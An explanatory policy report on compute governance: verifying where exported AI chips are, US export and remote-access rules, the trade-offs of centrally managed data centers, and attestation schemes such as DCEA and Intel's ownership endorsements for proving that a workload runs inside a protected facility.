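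GPS would give a more precise position, but its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Timing also needs no new hardware. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Developers have since demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

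### What a fast reply leaves open

A fast reply shows that something holding the chip's key is within a certain distance, but not who is using the chip or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

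The result is also worthless if the owner has copied the key to another device. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing each GPU by physical characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Accuracy would have to be extremely high in practice, since a 0.1% error rate would produce 1,000 false results each time a million chips were checked.

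Most smugglers would not need to extract anything from a chip, because they could simply disconnect it from the internet. It would keep working unless it also needed an operating license. The regulator would then have a list of chips that had stopped responding, including broken chips, chips in storage or air-gapped data centers, and chips in China.

Chips could also check on one another. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly confirm that their neighbors are still present. These checks show whether machines are still together, but not where they are. They would expose someone who sold a few servers out of a large installation, but would not have caught the smuggler who sent a whole order of 2,400 chips from Malaysia to China.

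### CSET's comparison of the methods

In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared ways to locate exported chips in *Tracking AI Chips*, judging each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They found that timed pings and physical inspections were the most feasible, and that pings were more robust than inventory software, inspections by mail or video, and other kinds of geolocation.

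CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspectors following up on suspicious results, and concludes that this would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Pings are more cost-effective than inspections, increasingly so as the number of chips grows, because a server can ping another thousand chips for very little while inspectors have to travel to every site. The IAPS figure of under $1 million covers only the ping software. CSET's system would also need inspectors and a body to keep track of where each chip is supposed to be.

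That record matters because chips change hands. If every seller were responsible only for its own customers, a chip sold three times could go untracked. CSET proposes making one entity (BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party) responsible for knowing each chip's intended location. To avoid conflicts of interest, a third party certified by BIS would run the servers. Companies could choose their own method at first, and BIS could impose one after a testing period.

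CSET expects location verification to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that its significant shortcomings have received too little attention. The Supermicro case suggests how valuable an early lead could be. Prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone, or about 16,000 chips at the average price in that case. A yearly inspection could easily have come after all of them had left. With weekly pings, the chips in the first shipment would have stopped responding within days, and the supplier could have held back the rest. Smugglers can replace a front company cheaply, but the new one has to win a supplier's trust before it can order thousands of chips.

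Random inspections can be efficient. Suppose an owner has secretly sold 10% of its chips and an inspector asks to see 30, chosen at random by serial number. The chance that all 30 are present is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If the owner has sold only 1%, the chance rises to 74%, and the inspector would have to check about 300 chips to bring it below 5%. Random checks therefore work well against an owner who has sold much of its stock, but poorly when many owners have each sold a small share.

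### The Chip Security Act

For a year and a half, the US Congress has been considering a bill that would require such checks. Within 180 days, the original *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025) would have required every advanced AI chip to have location verification before it could leave the country. License holders would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June, Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, lists four ways to comply:

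- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips, provided it keeps secure control of their operation, repair and disposal;
- timed pings from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

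The choice suits different kinds of owners. Audits can cover air-gapped data centers that pings cannot reach, and company statements suit large cloud providers that keep their own chips. The choice also means that a chip could comply without any hardware-enabled mechanism.

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism | Required within 180 days | Required within one year |
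| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years, then yearly for three years |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce considers appropriate | Required within two years of the study | Optional, within two years of the study |
| Altering how smuggled chips work | Part of the study | No longer listed in the study |

The June text also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence or physical changes to the hardware for location verification. This addresses part of Nvidia's objection to built-in controls, but it leaves smuggled chips running. Both versions would require Commerce to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms "at-scale", which determines whether mass evasion is profitable. Under the June text, that estimate could come a year after the first mechanisms become mandatory.

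In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticizes the March version of the act for delays that could postpone stronger mechanisms for about four years. Rehman, who has no legal background, also notes that "periodic" audits need not be random or come at short notice. This is a good objection because an owner who knows the date can borrow chips or delay a shipment until the inspectors leave.

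The direct cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Ten seems few for a system that might have to follow up on thousands of chips that stop reporting. The office also expects the bill's new duties for companies without export licenses to cost less than the federal threshold of $214 million a year. This excludes what licensed exporters would spend on the mechanisms themselves, because the law does not count license conditions as mandates.

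On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach three chip bills to the defense bill, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The negotiated text, released on December 8, includes the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote that week, so the measure was close to becoming law but not yet enacted. The defense bill would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips, which would affect companies that rent chips instead of buying them.

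### Whether Nvidia could do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a cosponsor of the bill, gave a different account to MIT Technology Review that November. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," but never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment, so the claim rests on the word of a supporter of the bill.

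The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Making a GPU answer a ping is simple, since newer chips can already sign statements and the method has worked on H100s. Running the system for millions of chips, including some whose owners are trying to defeat it, is much harder, and the association is right that nobody has tested this. But the June text would let companies use audits or statements where pings do not work, which weakens the claim that compliance might be infeasible.

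Nvidia already sells part of what a ping system would need. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor how their chips are performing across data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. The software is for the customer's own use, so it helps an honest company find a missing server, but a smuggler would have no reason to use it.

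Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU. The chip would have to pass a license check before it could connect. Smugglers could then no longer avoid detection just by keeping a chip silent, because they would also have to defeat the license check. But the license requirement would bring back the power to switch off other people's chips, which the June text was written to avoid requiring.

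## What changes when one operator keeps the chips

When an organization rents AI chips instead of buying them, the operator keeps the chips. This makes them easier to govern, because the people who use them don't have physical possession of them. But the operator gains most of the power that private owners would have had, so it matters a lot whether anyone can check what the operator does.

### The case for central custody

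The argument for managed data centers has six premises:

1. Tenants never touch the hardware, so they cannot attack it physically.
2. The operator has a fixed stock of chips and notices when one is missing.
3. Doors, cameras and management software record who had access.
4. One party installs security updates on all the chips.
5. The operator can withdraw a tenant's access at once.
6. A named company is answerable when something goes wrong.

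A tenant who wants to steal a signing key or get around a limit has to do it through software, on a machine that someone else controls. CNAS expected physical security to be the hardest part of governing chips, but that problem disappears when the attacker is a tenant. Tenants can still exploit software flaws, give a false identity or disguise the purpose of a job.

Chips are easier to count in one place. Private owners can report missing chips as broken, and a regulator would have to visit thousands of owners to check. At a single large site, the regulator could require the operator to keep every broken chip until an inspector had compared its serial number with the manufacturer's shipping records. Without an outside record like this, the regulator would have to rely on the operator's own inventory.

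Access logs work well against an employee acting alone, who would have to explain why they opened a server that needed no repair. But they are weak evidence about the company itself, because it keeps the logs and could edit them.

One operator could install a security update across a whole data center in days, while some private owners might never install it. The operator might still prefer to wait, because updates interrupt paying customers' work.

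A cloud operator can close a tenant's account in minutes without special hardware, whereas a chip with an operating license could keep running for weeks before the license expired. Neither measure recovers a model the user has already copied elsewhere.

The last premise concerns punishment. A smuggler loses little by abandoning a shell company. A data center with 100,000 GPUs would cost about $3.1 billion at the price per chip in the Supermicro case, so its owner has a lot to lose from a fine or a ban on buying more chips. But a large company is not necessarily trustworthy. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported suspicions that Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, had sold Chinese companies remote access to US chips. A company can be held accountable only if some government is able and willing to punish it.

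The premise about physical access holds however the operator behaves, but the others assume that the operator counts its chips, keeps accurate logs, installs updates and cuts off offenders. Hardware-enabled mechanisms on a privately held chip have to restrain the user. In a managed data center, ordinary software can do much of that, so these mechanisms are more useful for checking the operator.

### Four roles for cloud companies

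Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose using the companies that supply computing as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. Airlines already do something similar. They maintain security plans, keep records of passengers, check identities and refuse to let some people board. The paper gives cloud companies four corresponding roles:

- As a securer, the company protects model weights and customers' data from theft, and protects widely used AI services from attacks that could shut them down.
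- As a record keeper, it keeps track of how much computing each customer uses, which helps investigators trace an incident to a real person or organization.
- As a verifier, it checks who its customers are and whether they follow the rules, for example by confirming that they have reported training runs above a legal threshold.
- As an enforcer, it refuses or limits service to customers who break the rules, and can disable an AI system that spreads like a computer worm.

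Cloud companies already collect much of the necessary information for billing. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days. Each chip can perform at most 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so the largest possible total is:

10,000 × 60 × 86,400 × 1.98 × 10^15 ≈ 1.03 × 10^26

Real jobs run well below a chip's maximum speed, so the true figure would be lower, but the customer could not have exceeded this total on those chips. Heim and colleagues think providers could also use basic technical data to distinguish large-scale training from running a finished model. They note that a customer might try to disguise one as the other, and that making the classification robust is still an open problem. Disguising the job would not change the maximum calculated from the bill.

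Billing records do not show what data a model was trained on or whether its developer ran a particular safety test. Checking either currently requires access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing sensitive information.

In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 directed the US Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

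### The case for renting to foreign users

When the Commerce Department asked in 2023 how it should treat cloud access, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) argued that renting chips to foreign users gives the US more control than selling them. After a sale, the government has no direct control over who gets the chip next or how they use it. A cloud provider can keep checking who its customer is, measure how much computing the customer uses, and stop the service if circumstances change. It can also notice when small jobs add up to a large one, whereas a buyer of exported chips can combine many small purchases into a powerful cluster without the seller's knowledge.

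Heim and Egan recommended identity checks for customers whose computing exceeded a high threshold, initially 10^26 operations for a training run. Providers would refuse that much computing to organizations on the Entity List, the US government's list of restricted foreign parties. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers at that stage, which they expected to take business from American providers, encourage China to develop its own alternatives and send customers to countries with looser rules. They thought the US could wait until models posed a significant risk to national security, since it could cut off access at any time.

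However, waiting has a serious drawback because a tenant that has finished training a model can download the weights, after which ending its access cannot prevent misuse of the model. Heim and Egan's advice also rested on their judgment that the models of 2023 had not yet shown dangers that justified strong restrictions, which needs revisiting as models improve.

Customers could also avoid the threshold by splitting their work among several providers. To detect this, Heim and Egan suggest that providers use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names two lists share, to compare their lists of customers close to the threshold. They also suggest that providers report every six months how much computing they supply to each region. A surge in small jobs from Chinese customers might mean that one developer was splitting a large run, or that Chinese companies were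 sending minor work abroad to free their own chips for training.

### US rules on cloud access

For years, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not buy. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing cloud computing was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). By contrast, exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, as BIS (2026) reminded them in guidance dated May 31.

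BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, was an earlier attempt to govern data centers abroad. It included an updated authorization to make exports to approved foreign data centers easier. The government never enforced the rule and announced plans that May to drop it.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it and introduced two new requirements. They took effect on November 19, 2026, before the public comment period, which ends on January 19, 2027.

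The requirement on remote access applies to chips for any overseas data center that supplies large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores about 1,980 × 8 = 15,840, so the limit equals:

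12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s

This rule is far stricter than the threshold Heim and Egan proposed. Even at full speed, 760 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule also covers every company with a Chinese parent, while Heim and Egan would have cut off only listed organizations.

Exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. Chips for companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says these reports are due monthly.

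The table applies the two requirements to new H100s for a data center in Malaysia, leaving aside restrictions on particular companies.

| Operator and customers | License needed |
|---|---|
| Malaysian operator, local customers only | Yes |
| US operator, local customers only | No, but reports required |
| US operator, 500 H100s rented to Chinese companies | No, but reports required |
| US operator, 2,000 H100s rented to Chinese companies | Yes |
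| US operator, 2,000 H100s recommending products for a Chinese online shop | No, but reports required |

The last row reflects an exemption for commercial recommendation systems, which BIS considers less dangerous than other uses. For the exemption to apply, someone has to establish what the chips are doing, which creates a practical need for the verifier that Heim and colleagues describe.

The rule adds up computing across data centers that work as a single system, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a job between them. The rule also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese companies after the chips arrive. Operators that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. A customer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators might still stay under the limit at each one. It would struggle to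 train one model across the ten sites but could use them for separate jobs.

The rule controls the supply of chips to data centers, so it does not directly regulate rental, and it appears not to cover chips that never leave the US. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote access. When presenting the Senate bill, Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that BIS has no authority to require a license when foreign users reach US chips through the cloud. The House passed its version 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The restrictions would apply where remote use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

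The bill was still before Congress when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reviewed it in late July. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill's aim but argues that the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure is too narrow. By December, the remote-access licenses in the annual defense bill offered another route to similar controls.

The Cloud Security Act, a milder proposal that two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026). Voluntary reporting could help an honest provider, but it would do nothing about one that profits from ignoring misuse.

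The US has also set conditions on cloud use of the chips it allows into China. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* summarizes a rule that requires exporters to list intended remote users in China and seven other places, and to verify customer checks, physical security and limits on transferring model weights. The limits on weights address the main weakness of ending a tenant's access, but US regulators would find them hard to check inside a Chinese data center.

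### Inspecting a sample of the chips

Outsiders need some way to check the operator, and a large site makes random inspection practical. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that neither the US executive order nor the EU's proposed AI Act had developed practical means for such spot checks. The same arithmetic that finds missing chips also applies to chips that someone has tampered with:

chance of a find ≈ 1 − (1 − share tampered with)^(number inspected)

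Suppose an operator has tampered with 1% of its chips. Inspectors who examine 300 chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. If they overlook the tampering on half of the affected chips, the share they can detect falls to 0.5% and their chance of finding one falls to 78%.

The table shows how quickly the chance falls when fewer chips are involved. The last column assumes a fresh random sample of 300 every quarter.

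| Tampering at a site with 100,000 chips | One inspection | Four inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 chips, inspectors miss half | 78% | 99.8% |
| 100 chips | 26% | 70% |
| 1 chip | 0.3% | 1.2% |

These figures depend on how inspectors choose the chips. If the operator learns the selected serial numbers in advance, it can replace the affected hardware before the inspectors arrive. Inspectors might also save time by opening 75 trays with four GPUs each instead of examining 300 GPUs in different trays. If the operator had tampered with every GPU in 250 of its 25,000 trays, this would lower the chance of finding a tampered GPU from 95% to 53%, because the 75 trays count as only 75 independent checks.

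Inspectors may also miss tampering on every chip for the same reason. The 78% figure assumes that they have an independent 50% chance of missing it on each affected chip they examine. If there is instead a 50% chance that the operator has found a method that leaves no visible mark, the chance of finding tampering is only about 48%, and examining more chips cannot raise it above 50%. Inspectors therefore need several ways to examine a chip as well as a large sample.

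Sampling can deter an operator from breaking rules on a large scale, because a secret training run needs many chips and inspectors have to find only one that has been tampered with. If the fine were $1 billion, the expected penalty at the first inspection would be about $950 million for tampering with 1,000 chips and $3 million for tampering with one.

An attacker can steal a model by compromising a single machine. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a modern server with eight GPUs. A 10-gigabit connection could transfer it out in about nine minutes. Inspectors would have to examine 95% of the chips in the building to have a 95% chance of finding the compromised one, and the model would already be gone. Preventing theft requires continuous protection, such as encryption and limits on outgoing data.

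### Staff who maintain the machines

Central custody keeps tenants away from the hardware but gives the operator's employees daily access to it. At the hardware fault rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 37 faults a day. An operator could tamper with 1,000 GPUs in 250 trays and hide the visits among one week's repairs.

Operators can reduce this risk by sending technicians in pairs, swapping whole trays and repairing them in a monitored room. These precautions work well against one dishonest employee but do much less if management orders the tampering, since both technicians work for the same company. Catching that takes outside supervision of repairs or random inspections afterward.

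Because technicians maintain the hardware, a locked building with good access logs is not enough to establish that it is intact. Maintenance is still not a reason to prefer dispersed custody, since private owners also have technicians, and outsiders know even less about what they do.

### One breach, many chips

An attacker who takes over the software that manages a large data center may reach every machine in it. Whether this makes central custody worse depends on what the attacker wants. The table uses illustrative breach rates to compare 100 small sites with one large site that has better security.

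| | 100 sites with 1,000 chips each | One site with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach at each site per year | 5% | 1% |
| Expected number of chips exposed per year | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one breach per year | 99.4% | 1% |
| Chips exposed by a single breach | 1,000 | 100,000 |

A single site protects a model from theft much better than many sites that each hold a copy, because a thief needs to breach only one of them. But concentrating computing power in one place helps an attacker who wants to disable or hijack a great deal of it. The large site's advantage also depends on better security. If it had the same 5% breach rate as the small sites, it would expose the same number of chips on average, but all at once.

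Operators can limit how many chips a bad update or stolen password affects by dividing a site into sections with separate administrators and keys, and by updating one section at a time. This makes the site less convenient to manage, and an urgent repair would take longer to reach every chip.

### When the operator is also the developer

The roles that *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes for cloud companies are easiest to apply when the AI developer has a different owner. But Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the most advanced AI research takes place at the largest cloud companies or in close partnership with them, citing OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. A company that runs its own training jobs has little reason to report itself, and a cloud company may hesitate to cut off a customer it has invested in.

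Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to computing that a company supplies to itself, so it could not avoid them by calling a training run internal use. The conflict of interest would remain, because the operator would still write the records and there would be no separate customer to contradict them.

Fear of scandal may still keep a large company within domestic rules, especially if it faces random inspections and employees can report violations safely. But central custody alone gives a rival state no evidence it could trust.

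### Seizure by the host state

A government can take over a data center on its territory or secretly order the operator to help it. It could gain 100,000 working accelerators in a day from a managed data center, but if ownership were dispersed, it would have to find the chips first.

Companies can place their most valuable models in countries they trust, and tamper-responsive hardware could erase keys and weights before soldiers or officials reached them. Under the November rule, the US can also threaten countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter controls on future chips. These threats may deter a government that needs new chips every few years, but would matter less to one already willing to seize a foreign company's property.

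Cutting off spare parts would disable seized chips very slowly. If one hardware fault in ten permanently disables a GPU, about 1.35% of the chips would fail each year, and nearly 95% would still work after four years. Stopping them sooner would require operating licenses or an enclosure that destroys the chips. Operating licenses are therefore still useful in a managed data center, even though the operator does not need them to control its tenants.

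### Monitoring customers

A cloud company that checks identities, classifies workloads and reports to the government knows a great deal about its customers. Customers give the company usage data so that it can bill them, and passing the same data to a government exposes them to new risks, particularly if the government is foreign. Heim and Egan are therefore too optimistic when they argue that controls based on this data require no sacrifice of privacy because providers already collect it for billing.

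A high threshold would spare most customers, because few organizations rent enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations. A limit equivalent to 760 H100s would affect many more. Private set intersection would reduce what competing providers learn about one another's clients. Checking a workload's contents would be much more intrusive than measuring its size, unless the check runs in an area the provider cannot read.

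Renting chips to foreign tenants appeals to the US because the provider can withdraw access at once. That ability gives the provider and its government a more immediate kill switch than any license built into a chip, and a country that runs its hospitals or ministries on rented American chips would be accepting that risk. Some countries will therefore prefer to own chips, even at a higher price, so managed data centers are unlikely to replace private ownership entirely.

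### Custody and the likely adversary

Central custody has a large advantage over dispersed custody when the adversary is the tenant, but the advantage is much less certain when the adversary is the operator or host state. In the table, dispersed custody means that customers who would otherwise be tenants buy the chips and keep them on their own premises.

| Adversary | Dispersed custody | Managed custody | Easier to govern |
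|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Owns the chips, and can open, move or resell them | Has remote access only; can exploit software, lie about its identity or split jobs among providers | Managed |
| Operator | Many small operators can each tamper in private, but each controls few chips | One company controls the staff, logs and building, and can cheat on a large scale | Managed, if outsiders can inspect it |
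| Host state | Has to find chips held by many owners, but can protect smugglers | Can seize the whole site or secretly order the operator to cooperate | Dispersed against sudden seizure; managed if keys and chips resist seizure |

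## Proving that a workload runs inside the protected data center

A managed data center's guards and locked doors protect only the workloads that run inside it, and a remote customer cannot see where a workload is running. Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI model that reads patient records, and promises that the model runs in Google's data center. The company could instead run it on a server in its own warehouse, where its staff can open the case. Ordinary attestation would not expose this, because it identifies the processor and the software, which can be genuine in either building. Timing the replies would not help much either if the warehouse were a kilometer from the data center.

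The building matters because confidential computing withstands only some physical attacks. Encryption protects memory that someone removes and tries to read elsewhere, but the chip makers do not promise to stop someone who tampers with a running machine. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues report in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys using equipment costing under $1,000. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), named after one of these attacks, repeats that such attacks are outside the scope of its products' protections. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments…* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix.

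Anyone who holds such a key can sign a valid report for a workload that has no protection. The makers assume that the machine stands in a guarded building, but the attestation contains no evidence that it does. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* calls this the physical-access gap. Flashbots runs confidential computing services for cryptocurrency trading, where the parties often don't know each other and have no contract. *Proof of Cloud* has six authors, five of whom are affiliated with Flashbots.

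### Adding the operator's signature

The operator knows which servers are in its buildings. *Proof of Cloud* therefore proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which combines Intel's evidence about the workload with evidence from the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores measurements and signs them. The operator issues a certificate for each TPM in its data centers. The procedure has four steps:

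1. **Measured launch.** When the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the host software, including the hypervisor, and records the results in the TPM's registers.
2. **Sealed key.** The host software includes a virtual TPM, a program that does a TPM's job for a virtual machine. It creates a signing key sealed to the recorded measurements, which means that the key works only while the registers hold the approved values. The physical TPM signs a statement vouching for this key, which links it to the operator's certificate.
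3. **Hash in the workload's report.** The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key into its own attestation report, which Intel's hardware-backed key then signs.
4. **Joint check.** The verifier sends a random number and gets back the workload's report and a signed statement from the virtual TPM, called a quote. It checks both signatures and their certificates, and looks for its number in both. It then confirms that the hash in the report belongs to the key that signed the quote.

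The verifier also compares measurements. Intel's hardware and the virtual TPM each record how the virtual machine started, so their records should agree.

These steps describe the stricter version, for a customer who rents a whole server and installs its own host software. In an ordinary cloud rental, the operator runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, so the verifier has to trust the operator to run them properly as well as to guard the building.

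### A workload on one machine and a quote from another

Suppose the company runs its model on machine A in the warehouse and rents machine B from Google. When a hospital asks for evidence, the company sends the workload's report from A and a quote from B. Both are genuine, so a hospital that checked them separately would accept them. The table uses four-digit numbers in place of real hashes.

| Check | Both from B | Report from A, quote from B |
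|---|---|---|
| Intel's certificate for the workload's report | Valid | Valid |
| Google's certificate for the TPM | Valid | Valid |
| Hospital's random number | In both | In both |
| Key hash in the workload's report | 9052 | 4417 |
| Hash of the key that signed the quote | 9052 | 9052 |
| Result | Accepted | Rejected |

The workload on A recorded the hash of A's key, but B's key signed the quote. The company cannot move B's key to A, because the key is sealed to B. It cannot use a quote from A either, because Google never issued a certificate for A's TPM.

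Rezabek and colleagues identify a machine using the operator's certificate for the TPM and a unique hardware ID in the Intel evidence. They stress that two machines running the same software produce the same startup measurements, so comparing those measurements would not have been enough to identify a machine.

If the company has extracted A's Intel key, it could sign a report containing any hash, including 9052, so the hardware ID becomes essential. The certificate for the stolen key would still carry the ID of A's processor. A hospital with Google's list of processors and their paired TPMs would see that A was not on it. So DCEA needs a reliable inventory as well as matching hashes, at least against the kind of attack that motivated it.

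### The proof and the prototype

Rezabek and colleagues prove that DCEA is as secure as a hypothetical confidential processor that could itself attest to being in the cloud. The proof covers an attacker who controls all the software on the host and every message that passes through it. Its one weakness is a step that relies on a conjecture in the underlying mathematical framework.

The result also depends on several assumptions about the hardware and the operator:

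- Nobody tampers physically with servers in the data center.
- The operator issues certificates only for TPMs in its own buildings.
- Nobody compromised the machine before it arrived, and the operator clears its keys before it leaves.
- Nobody can forge the hardware's signatures.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because the 2025 attacks made such forgeries possible for anyone with a suitable server at home. The proof shows that software attacks cannot combine evidence from two machines, but it does not cover attacks that use extracted keys.

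The prototype runs on Google Cloud with Intel's TDX. Of the five cloud companies the paper compares, only Google fully supported both versions of DCEA. The researchers ran each operation 500 times. Getting a quote from the virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds, getting a TDX attestation report took 0.05 seconds, and comparing the two took 0.2 seconds, or roughly 0.6 seconds in total.

That total applies to an ordinary cloud rental. On servers that the researchers fully controlled, a quote from the physical TPM took 0.55 seconds and a TDX report took 1.1 seconds. The comparison brings the total to nearly 1.9 seconds, although the machine can prepare the quote and the report at the same time. Either delay is minor for a check that a customer makes once per session. A change to the host software after the check goes unnoticed until the next one, so a cautious verifier would repeat the check.

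DCEA can also reveal more than a tenant wants to share, because the virtual TPM's certificate often names the cloud region. Rezabek and colleagues suggest making the comparison inside the protected virtual machine and releasing only a yes-or-no result.

Phala, a confidential computing company, already combines TDX reports with Google's virtual TPM in one of its products, an approach similar to DCEA.

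### Intel's ownership endorsements

Intel has its own, simpler method, the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), which is a signed statement that a particular server belongs to a named owner. The verifier checks whether the server ID in the attestation evidence matches the one in the endorsement. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) set out the format in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

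Google has built a version for its own cloud. *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes how customers can look up a processor's ID in a registry of Google's machines. Flashbots has added this lookup to its verification software, but would prefer POE because any hosting company could adopt it.

| | DCEA | Intel's POE | Google's registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | The workload runs on a certified server with approved host software | The server belongs to a named owner | The server belongs to Google |
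| What the operator must provide | TPM certificates, access to the TPMs and a measured launch | A signed statement for each server and an accurate inventory | A public registry of its processors |
| Status | Prototype | Draft format with Intel tools | In use |

Intel's tools are recent. The first release of its generator only extracted the IDs, according to a forum post by Benny_Intel in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*. The July 2026 draft describes open-source tools that also sign and check endorsements.

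POE's main advantage over DCEA is that it requires less from the operator. Flashbots expects some cloud companies to resist giving customers access to TPMs, because doing so adds work and may expose internal details. But POE provides no evidence about the hypervisor. A dishonest employee could run an altered hypervisor on a properly endorsed server, and researchers have shown that a malicious hypervisor can extract some secrets from a protected virtual machine.

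An endorsement can also remain valid after the server leaves the data center. Intel's generator makes endorsements valid for five years by default, and the format has no built-in way to revoke an individual endorsement. If an operator sells a server after three years without resetting it, the new owner could run it in a warehouse and, for another two years, produce convincing evidence that it is still in the data center. A factory reset prevents this by giving the server a new ID, but a thief would have no reason to perform one.

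Endorsements that expire sooner would limit the damage. If each lasted a month, a site with 12,500 servers would need 150,000 signatures a year, which a computer could easily produce. The operator would have to confirm each month that the servers were still there, or the new signatures would add nothing.

Bronk and colleagues let the verifier decide whose signature to accept. They allow someone other than the owner to sign and have in mind a contractor acting for the owner, but the same format would also let an inspector sign after visiting the site.

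### When reputation is enough

DCEA, POE and Google's registry all rely on the operator's assurance as well as Intel's. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data center as a disinterested third party, arguing that an operator that attacked its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain.

For most customers of a large cloud company, this is a reasonable bet. The company would gain little from any one customer's data, and the attack would need people willing to get equipment past the guards, open a running server and keep quiet afterward. Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, argues that ordering staff to steal from customers makes no business sense because "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business." The quote appears in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by someone at the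 blockchain company Ritual.

The argument depends on the size of the prize and the chance of discovery. Cheating is a bad bet for the operator as long as:

gain < chance of discovery × loss if discovered

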